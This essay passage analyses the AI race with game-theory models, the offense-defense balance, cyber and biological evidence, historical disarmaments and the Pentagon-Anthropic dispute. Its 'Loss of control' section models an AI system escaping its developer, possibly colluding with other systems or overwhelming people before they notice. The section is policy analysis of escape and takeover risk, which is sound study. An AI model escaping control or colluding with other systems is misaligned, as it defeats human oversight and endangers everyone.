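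They illustrate this with a table in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (This reading assumes that the table lists the column player's payoff first. Under the usual convention, cooperation would be best whatever the other state did.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do so. The threshold is this low because a state that races alone is assumed to get only 2. Someone who thinks that such a state would probably stay in control and dominate the world would replace the 2 with a number above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

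Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one model can produce either game. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If at least one of them accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of finishing first, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

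(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c*, despite the harm they do themselves, and in a trust game if *c* is larger. For example, if *A* − *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 3, and any cost above 3 makes mutual restraint stable. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that nobody can leave the race unless the risk of doom is well above 50%. It argues that the threshold depends on how bad doom would be. Ash's 50% would be right if doom were only as bad as victory is good, but if doom is nine times as bad, any risk above 10% makes the race a trust game. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, so by their own estimates a stable agreement might be possible.

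In that essay's model, the crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because during a pause nobody builds anything and so nobody loses. If a pause only slows everyone down, someone still wins eventually, and a developer might race because it expects to lose the slower contest. A permanent or open-ended ban, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, therefore has an advantage over a slowdown.

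### A worked example

A simplified example with hypothetical numbers shows how these assumptions work together. Two equal developers each choose to race or pause. The winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A lone racer always wins, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each racer adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe, which would give both developers a payoff of −*C* instead. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

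With *W* = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

| Situation | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15*C* |
| It pauses alone | −0.15*C* |
| Both race | 0.361 − 0.2775*C* |

If its rival pauses, a developer gains by racing when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, or when *C* is below about 2.33. If its rival races, it gains by racing when *C* is below about 2.83. Racing is therefore dominant, meaning best whatever the rival does, when *C* is below 2.33. The developers are in a trust game when *C* is between 2.33 and 2.83, and pausing is dominant when *C* is above 2.83. If the loser keeps half the value of the prize (*W* = 0.5), these thresholds fall to about 0.67 and 0.92. A developer that expects a decent life if its rival wins therefore needs much less fear of catastrophe before it will pause.

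For anyone who thinks human extinction would be a hundred times as bad as winning is good, *C* is far above all of these thresholds, so it is puzzling that anyone races. Developers may race because they think the risk is much lower than 15%. If each racer adds only a 1% risk, racing stays dominant until *C* reaches 49. Two people who agree about the value of survival can therefore disagree about which game the developers are playing, and evidence about the danger may do more to end a race than greater trust among the racers.

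### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., May 2026) presents a fuller model of two states that choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing for safety. It uses the same winner's advantage *W* and cost of uncontrolled AI *C*, and adds a capability gap between the states and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

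Four worlds can result. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so damaging that both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

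For two equal states with *W* = 1 and little uncertainty, their formulas make the race a trust game when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a far wider range than in the simplified example. The lower threshold falls because a lone racer wins only 82% of the time. The upper threshold rises because only the winner's carelessness matters, so a second racer raises the total danger only from about 12% to 15%. In the simplified example, a second racer raises it from 15% to about 28%, which gives a developer a stronger reason to stay out even when its rival has started.

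This matters for the claim that racing is generally a trust game. How often that holds depends partly on the technical question of how much a second careless project adds to the danger from the first. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race might go on to build its own superintelligence, a possibility their model leaves out.

A capability gap can also remove the trust game. Suppose *C* is 2.5 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the trailing state races because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Two equally capable states with the same fear of catastrophe would be in a trust game. A rival may therefore race even when the leader is cautious, which weakens the hope that the strongest developer can safely go first.

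The 15% figure is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Those surveys did not measure how much danger comes from racing rather than pausing, and in the model, pausing carries no risk.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move the world toward a pause. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. But public fear of AI changes the game between states only if it changes what their leaders want. Much of this evidence also comes from 2023 and 2024, and Donald Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a *W* close to 1.

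### Assurance without a sovereign

In a trust game, each side will cooperate without being forced if it knows that the other side is cooperating. Hobbes therefore concludes too quickly that fear makes a sovereign necessary. A sovereign can provide this assurance by punishing anyone who cheats, but inspectors can also provide it by showing that nobody has cheated. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellite surveillance, outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips, a system that the states in an agreement could mostly run themselves.

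The first question is whether the rival is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. But Roussel and colleagues cite an American commentary that points to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. One company's plan doesn't establish what the Chinese government wants, but an American official relying only on public statements could reasonably worry.

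Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In the simplified example, however, the verification needed depends more on how much a developer would gain or lose by breaking the agreement. With *W* = 1 and *C* = 2.4, both developers pausing is far better for each than both racing, yet a developer must be about 85% sure of its rival before it pauses. At *C* = 2.5 it needs to be 63% sure, and at *C* = 2.8 only 6%. Mutual restraint is worth almost the same in all three cases, but the gain or loss from breaking the agreement changes much more. So verification can be loose if a developer gains little from cheating even when it succeeds, but must be strict if cheating is nearly as good as cooperating.

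Inspection can also reveal too much. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two fierce rivals who know nothing about either side's capability run a 50% risk of disaster when *μ* = 1. If they learn how capable they both are, the risk rises to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman discuss a related problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control, where monitoring strict enough to prove compliance may expose military secrets. Ideally, inspectors would report only whether a forbidden training run had taken place, not how close either side was to building superintelligence.

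Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centers and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. The second claim is doubtful, since companies can train commercial models in the same buildings. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. By then an agreement might have to reassure dozens of parties instead of two.

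Verification alone does not help in a prisoner's dilemma or in Subversion, because at least one side wants to race even when it knows the other has paused. The payoffs have to change. Among companies, a court can change them by imposing penalties. In the simplified example with *W* = 1 and *C* = 1, a fine on racing worth about a quarter of the prize would make pausing dominant. States have no court that can do this, but they can share the benefits of AI. In the Subversion case above, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.5 this way would make the trailing state pause if it believed the leader's promise to share.

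## The assumption that attack beats defense

The case for an AI monopoly depends heavily on offense dominance, the assumption that attack beats defense. Even if most rivals agree to hold back, some will keep powerful AI or build it in secret. This matters less if defenders can stop nearly every attack, because many companies and states can then safely hold powerful AI at the same time. But if one attacker can ruin everyone, each extra holder adds to the danger, and it makes sense to want as few as possible.

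Hobbes made a similar assumption about people when he wrote that the weakest can kill the strongest. But a killer in his state of nature kills one person or a few, and a sovereign's rule can survive occasional murders. Hobbes's sovereign also keeps order mostly through fear of punishment. If a single attack with AI could kill millions, punishing the attacker afterwards would be little use, and some attackers would not care about punishment. An AI sovereign would have to stop attacks before they happened, which is harder than what Hobbes required of his sovereign.

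### Jervis's four worlds

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why some rivals manage to live without a common power while others end up at war. The security dilemma in his title is a situation in which what one party does to make itself safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis thought its severity depended on two things. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The other is whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. Together they produce four worlds:

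| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Peaceful states arm and strike first, just as aggressors do | Arming alarms others, but everyone can still be fairly safe |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states are secure, and aggressors give themselves away |

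Hobbes's farmer, who has to master his neighbors before they master him, belongs in the top left of Jervis's table. Jervis thought most of history was closer to the top right, because fortifications and obstacles usually favor the defender, but armies can be used to attack or defend. Like Bull, he thought states were less fragile than Hobbes's individuals. He argued that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger unit or to attack at the slightest provocation. If AI made states as easy to destroy as people are to kill, it would strengthen the case for a sovereign over them.

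AI developers seem to belong in the top row. A data center that trains a model to repair software can also train one to break into it, and an inspector looking at the building could not tell the difference. But some uses of AI are plainly defensive. A country that fixes its software or stockpiles vaccines does not threaten its neighbors.

It is hard to say whether AI favors attack or defense, and a wrong answer can be dangerous. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that attack had a large advantage, so they armed heavily and rushed to mobilize. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead. People who wrongly convince governments that AI favors attack could cause some of the behavior they fear.

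A greater advantage for attackers isn't always worse. In a model of two states, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that a strong defensive advantage is best and a moderate offensive advantage is worst, because states pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but smaller and quicker. But even a small, quick war could be catastrophic if the weapon could kill most of humanity.

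### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because students would eventually work out the method, and no government could collect all the glass and metal.

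According to his hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when national security is at stake.
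- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

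Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which a world could be vulnerable. In "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it. In "safe first strike", only a few powerful states can cause the destruction, but each has a strong incentive to strike first. In "worse global warming", millions of people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. In his last case, "surprising strangelets", people who are cooperating well cause the destruction by accident, using a technology they wrongly think is safe.

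The easy nukes case is the closest to the usual argument for an AI monopoly. Bostrom calls the people who would use such a weapon whatever the consequences the "apocalyptic residual". States may be able to deter one another, for example by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but threats do not work on people who are willing to die. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10% if a new weapon would let an average person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The reduction is so small because one person with the most powerful weapons would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

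His general remedies are much stronger policing within states and governance among them. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system because he thinks people already appreciate them. Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to want a powerful enforcer, but not yet an AI monopoly, since the enforcer need not hold the dangerous technology itself.

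### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose *n* independent holders of dangerous AI each have a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.1%, ten holders produce a yearly risk of about 1%, and a thousand produce 63%. A defense that stops 99% of attempts reduces each holder's *p* to 0.001%, which lowers the risk from a thousand holders to about 1%, as much as cutting their number to ten would.

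The formula strongly supports having few holders, but its support for having only one is weaker. Going from a thousand holders to ten cuts the yearly risk by 62 percentage points. Going from ten to one cuts it by less than one more point, and only if the single holder is no more dangerous than each of the ten was. A single holder with a yearly risk of 1% would be as dangerous as the ten combined. Even at 0.1% a year, a single holder would have nearly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over a century.

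Who counts as a holder also matters. A company's customers are not really holders if it keeps its model on its own servers and reliably blocks dangerous requests, but anyone with suitable hardware becomes one if it publishes the weights. The risk of misuse with five careful companies might therefore be much closer to the risk under a monopoly than to the risk if one of them publishes the weights of its best model. A licensing system that stopped dangerous models from spreading would provide most of the benefit that a monopoly would have under the formula.

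The assumption that holders are independent is unrealistic, and it can make the benefit of having fewer holders look too large or too small. If all ten developers train their systems with the same flawed method, they may fail together. Suppose half of each developer's 0.1% risk comes from a shared flaw that would affect everyone at once. The total risk for ten developers is then about 0.55% rather than 1%, so moving to a monopoly reduces the risk by less. But developers who race may make one another more careless. Each developer's risk, *p*, then rises with the number of developers, *n*, and the simple formula understates the benefit of having fewer.

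Attackers can also try more than once. A defense that stops 99% of independent attempts lets through 63% of attackers who make a hundred attempts each. If each attacker among the thousand holders did this, the yearly risk would be 47% rather than 1%. AI could make repeated attempts easy, so defenders have to catch attackers or learn from failed attempts, as well as block each attempt.

### What happens when both sides invest more

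Powerful AI would give both attackers and defenders more resources, so today's balance between them may be a poor guide to the future. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of hacking is the easiest to follow. A program contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and a defender finds *D*, with neither number larger than *N*, and the two searches are unrelated. The defender fixes whatever it finds. On average, the attacker is left with

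*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws that it can use. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, it has 25. But if each finds 90, it is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender has found nearly everything, so the attacker has little left to exploit.

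This pattern appears when defenders can cover every route of attack and attacks on a fully covered route fail. Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average one of ten missiles gets past ten interceptors, and a hundred of a thousand get past a thousand. Defenders can't easily fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, although pathogens may be the most important case.

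Even for software, the later phase, which favors defenders, may not arrive. The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers, including AI systems, constantly write new code, which can introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. Better tools might also lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would help defenders by leaving fewer flaws that only attackers know about.

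Optimists often argue that the balance between attack and defense has rarely changed, since death rates from conflict show no clear long-run trend despite enormous advances in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The First World War supports this reply. Defense had the advantage, but millions died because the armies kept attacking.

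### Evidence from software

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence guided in part by over 100 experts, found no clear advantage for attackers or defenders in cybersecurity. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws organizers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made cyberattacks worse overall, and thought the balance would depend partly on who had access to the best models. They noted that defenders have a lasting handicap because hospitals and power companies need reliable tools, but there is no standard way to check AI security tools, while attackers can try whatever might work.

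Two months after that survey, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

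Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic, reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals, at three levels of access.

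The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability to attack than of the balance between attack and defense.

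*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw (discovery) from turning it into a working attack (exploitation). Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on discovery was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 major organizations was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but the organizations were also spending far more on looking for them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by contrast, describes discovery as the model's most significant advance.

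This disagreement matters because defenders need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them. If AI improves mainly at exploitation, attackers seem to gain more. But Epoch AI also found that exploitation helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from chasing false alarms.

The experience with curl, a widely used library for transferring data, gives defenders some reason for hope. Its codebase is one of the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, which is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts once defenders have searched thoroughly. In a much-quoted test on the Firefox browser, Mythos turned flaws into working attacks 72% of the time, but *Against credulous AI hype* points out that the test left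 out critical defenses and that nearly every success used the same two bugs, which developers have since fixed. Most software has had far less scrutiny, however, and Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force defenders to patch much faster.

Skeptics doubt that Mythos changed the balance between attack and defense much. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the model makes attacks cheaper, but that the leading intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years. If so, the world already lives with several states that can do what Mythos does, and the newer danger is that many more people will be able to. Cato Institute's *Does Cyber Offense Have Advantage* goes further and finds no evidence that attack is the best course in cyberspace. It adds that scholars have never agreed on how to measure the balance.

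Glasswing supports both sides of the monopoly debate. Anthropic acted somewhat like a small, temporary monopolist, since it let only users it chose have the model. But it used this control to strengthen many independent defenders, and it did not need to stop others from building a similar model. Its lead was probably a matter of months, since Epoch AI placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the same trend. A short head start is enough if defenders can fix the worst flaws in that time, but not if the fixes take years, as Anthropic warned they might.

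### Evidence from biology

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that AI could remove a protection against biological attacks by giving people who want to kill at random the skill to make a biological weapon. These people usually lack that skill now, while those who have it have usually spent years in training and have a lot to lose. This is Bostrom's easy nukes case, with a pathogen in place of the bomb. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably end within a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

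Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Some earlier studies of how much AI helps in practice found little or no effect, but a later one found substantial help with tasks that stand in for parts of weapons development. An attacker still has to obtain equipment and restricted materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. Specialized biological tools are less well protected than general models, and a survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

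The usual reply is that AI is the best defense against AI. Anthropic makes this case for software, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. In biology, AI could help detect outbreaks and design vaccines and drugs. But a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before people receive it, whereas software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Amodei is more hopeful about defense in cyberspace than in biology, partly because pathogens, unlike treatments, spread by themselves.

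Biological defense can be slower than the attack if it stops the attacker earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA for everyone, so that nobody would need their own machine. Better ventilation and other forms of societal resilience would reduce the harm from outbreaks that still occurred. These measures would work whichever AI an attacker used, and none requires an AI monopoly. Until they are in place, the risk of biological attack is the strongest reason to keep the number of holders of dangerous AI small.

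### Loss of control

A monopoly on dangerous AI does not rule out loss of control, because loss of control begins as an accident rather than an attack. Once a system has escaped, however, the people trying to stop it face an attacker, and then it matters who else has powerful AI.

Suppose each of ten developers has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of its AI system, and the other nine can use their own systems to contain an escaped one 95% of the time. The total risk of an uncontained escape is then about 0.05% a year, half the risk from a single developer with the same 0.1% chance and no others to contain its system. If the others succeed only 80% of the time, the total is about 0.2%, and a single developer is safer. With *n* developers, the risk is lower than with one if the others can contain more than 1 − 1/*n* of escapes, which is 90% for ten developers and 99.9% for a thousand.

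If a superintelligence could overwhelm everyone before they noticed, there might be almost no chance of containing it, and every additional developer would add to the risk. Other developers' systems might also share its flaws or cooperate with it. A monopolist could keep several separately trained systems to guard against one another, although a single organization might repeat the same mistake in all of them.

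The extra time a monopoly might allow could still matter. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They could have waited if they had no rival, but fear of a German bomb might have persuaded them to go ahead anyway.

Time helps less against a mistake nobody suspects. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and thought it could not exceed 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because one form of lithium they had assumed would contribute nothing contributed a great deal. An AI monopolist might also have fewer independent experts around it to notice such an error.

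## How states disarmed armed rivals, and whether AI companies are a similar case

If the world would be safer with fewer holders of dangerous AI, somebody has to take it away from the rest. States have disarmed rivals before. In medieval Europe, lords, towns and bishops kept their own armed men, and a king was often only the most prominent of many lords. By the time Weber defined the state in 1919, most European governments had eliminated these independent forces. Some writers treat this history as a precedent for governments to take control of AI companies, so it matters how rulers disarmed their rivals and who those rivals were.

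### How one ruler ended up with the arms

The German sociologist Norbert Elias, in *The Civilizing Process* (1939), explained the monopoly of force as the result of a long elimination contest. His account starts with many lords of roughly equal strength who lived off their land. A lord who did not expand would eventually face a neighbor who had, so even contented lords had to compete, like Hobbes's farmer. Each contest removed one lord and added his land to another's, which left fewer and larger competitors for the next. Even if sixteen lords start out equally strong and fight in pairs, one of them holds everything after four rounds.

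Elias's main example was France, where Louis VI spent much of the early twelfth century subduing castle owners in his own lands around Paris. Later kings absorbed the great duchies. Kings used soldiers to collect taxes and taxes to pay soldiers, so their monopolies on force and taxation strengthened each other. But Elias thought the winning king was less free than he looked, because he needed thousands of officials to run a large territory. The more he relied on them, the more his family's private monopoly became a public institution. People who expect an AI monopoly to become accountable over time are hoping for a similar change. In France that change took centuries and a revolution, and it happened because the king depended on other people, which AI might make less necessary.

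The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave war a larger role. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he argued that European rulers built states as a by-product of trying to defeat other rulers. War cost money, so they had to tax their subjects and subdue anyone at home strong enough to refuse. They also protected the subjects who paid. A disarmed countryside yielded more tax, which paid for a larger army. Tilly compared this to a protection racket, because rulers had created some of the dangers that their subjects paid to escape. His account gives subjects good reason to fear the ruler who protects them, whereas Hobbes argued that people choose a sovereign because they fear one another.

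By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Rulers who failed to disarm their rivals often lost their states, so looking only at the states that survived makes disarmament seem more reliable than it was.

In both Elias's and Tilly's accounts, the eventual monopolist starts out as one of the competitors. The kings of France won a contest over land and soldiers, but Elias's account does not imply that the winner of one contest will win the next. If AI became the main source of power, as land once was, a company could win.

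### Four disarmaments

In August 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled most of Japan, forbade farmers to own swords, spears, bows or guns. He told them that weapons made taxes hard to collect and led to uprisings. He said officials would melt down the metal to make nails and bolts for a Great Buddha in Kyoto, which would benefit the farmers in this life and the next. He also had the land surveyed, which showed his officials who farmed each plot, and in 1591 he forbade warriors to become farmers or townspeople.

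The sword hunt was incomplete. Villagers kept many guns for hunting and protecting crops. Hideyoshi also let the regional lords keep their armies, which he needed. He relied on the lords to collect the weapons, and in 1592 he sent many of them to invade Korea. He died in 1598, and two years later the lords fought one another over who would rule Japan.

In July 1626 Louis XIII of France, advised by Cardinal Richelieu, ordered the demolition of fortified towns and castles in the interior of the kingdom. He complained about the cost of useless garrisons and about troublemakers who took refuge in strongholds. He kept the frontier fortresses, which he needed against Spain. The Protestant port of La Rochelle fell after a siege of more than a year, and in the peace of 1629 the crown took away the Protestants' fortified towns but left them the right to worship. Great nobles still raised armies against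 the crown again during the civil wars that began in 1648.

The settlement of 1629 was a kind of narrow mandate. The king took the walls and garrisons that made the Protestants a military threat, and for a time he left the rest of their lives alone. His son, Louis XIV, withdrew their right to worship in 1685, when they no longer had fortresses to help them resist.

In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson described how governments had long licensed private armed groups to use violence abroad. Privateers, for example, were private ships with permission to attack enemy merchant ships and keep a share of the proceeds. They were cheap for governments with small navies, but many of their crews turned to piracy when a war ended. In 1717 Britain offered to pardon pirates who surrendered. It then sent a governor and warships to their base in the Bahamas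 and hanged many who carried on.

Thomson argued that states could not eliminate piracy for good while they licensed privateering, which was nearly the same thing. In 1856 the powers that had fought the Crimean War agreed in the Declaration of Paris to abolish privateering. The United States never signed, but announced in 1898 that it would follow the rule in its war with Spain. Governments also restricted mercenaries, because citizens who fought for foreign rulers could draw a neutral country into war. The United States passed an early law of this kind in 1794, after a French envoy recruited Americans to fight Britain and Spain.

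The end of privateering gives the least support to the argument for a single sovereign, because no power stood above the states that gave up privateers. Each state could police its own ports and subjects, and each gained when the others did the same, much as in a trust game.

The East India Company is the closest of the four cases to an AI company. It began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal charter, conquered much of India from the 1750s onward, and came to command more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Parliament took control gradually. It began to regulate the Company's government of India in 1773, set up a board to supervise the Company in 1784, and ended its commercial business in 1833. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and armed forces to the Crown.

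The Company's shareholders kept receiving dividends until 1874, whereas Ackerman wants AI companies confiscated without payment. The soldiers were harder to transfer. Thousands of the European troops objected to serving the Crown without a new enlistment bonus, and about 10,000 took a discharge instead. If a government nationalized an AI company, its researchers could leave too. The government would also have to move faster than Parliament, which took over the Company 85 years after first seriously regulating it, and only after a disaster.

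### When politicians prefer to leave rivals armed

Colombia suggests that not every government wants a monopoly of force. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Rafael Santos (2013) asked in *The Monopoly of Violence* why paramilitary groups there had stayed armed for so long. Landowners and drug traffickers had backed the groups against left-wing guerrillas, and around 2001 the groups' national federation decided to influence elections as well.

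Acemoglu and colleagues compared places with more and less paramilitary activity before and after that decision. Votes moved toward politicians the paramilitaries favored in places where the groups were strong. Senators who got more of their votes from these places were more likely to support lenient treatment for paramilitaries. The groups also tended to persist where they had delivered votes to a president whose policies they liked. This doesn't prove that politicians tolerated the groups because of the votes, since some places may have been both harder to police and friendlier to those politicians. But it fits the explanation that a politician has little reason to disarm a group that helps him win.

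AI companies can offer a government things it wants, such as campaign money, economic growth and better weapons, even though they don't force people at gunpoint to vote for it. A government may therefore leave a company alone for as long as the company is useful, even if it is becoming dangerous.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the United States government and the AI company Anthropic fought openly over who should decide how the military uses AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

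That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI could make possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

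On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

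Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

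On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges applied a broader law, from 2018, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law required no bad motive. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but unlike her, it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

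Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that officials will use the law to force companies to accept the government's terms.

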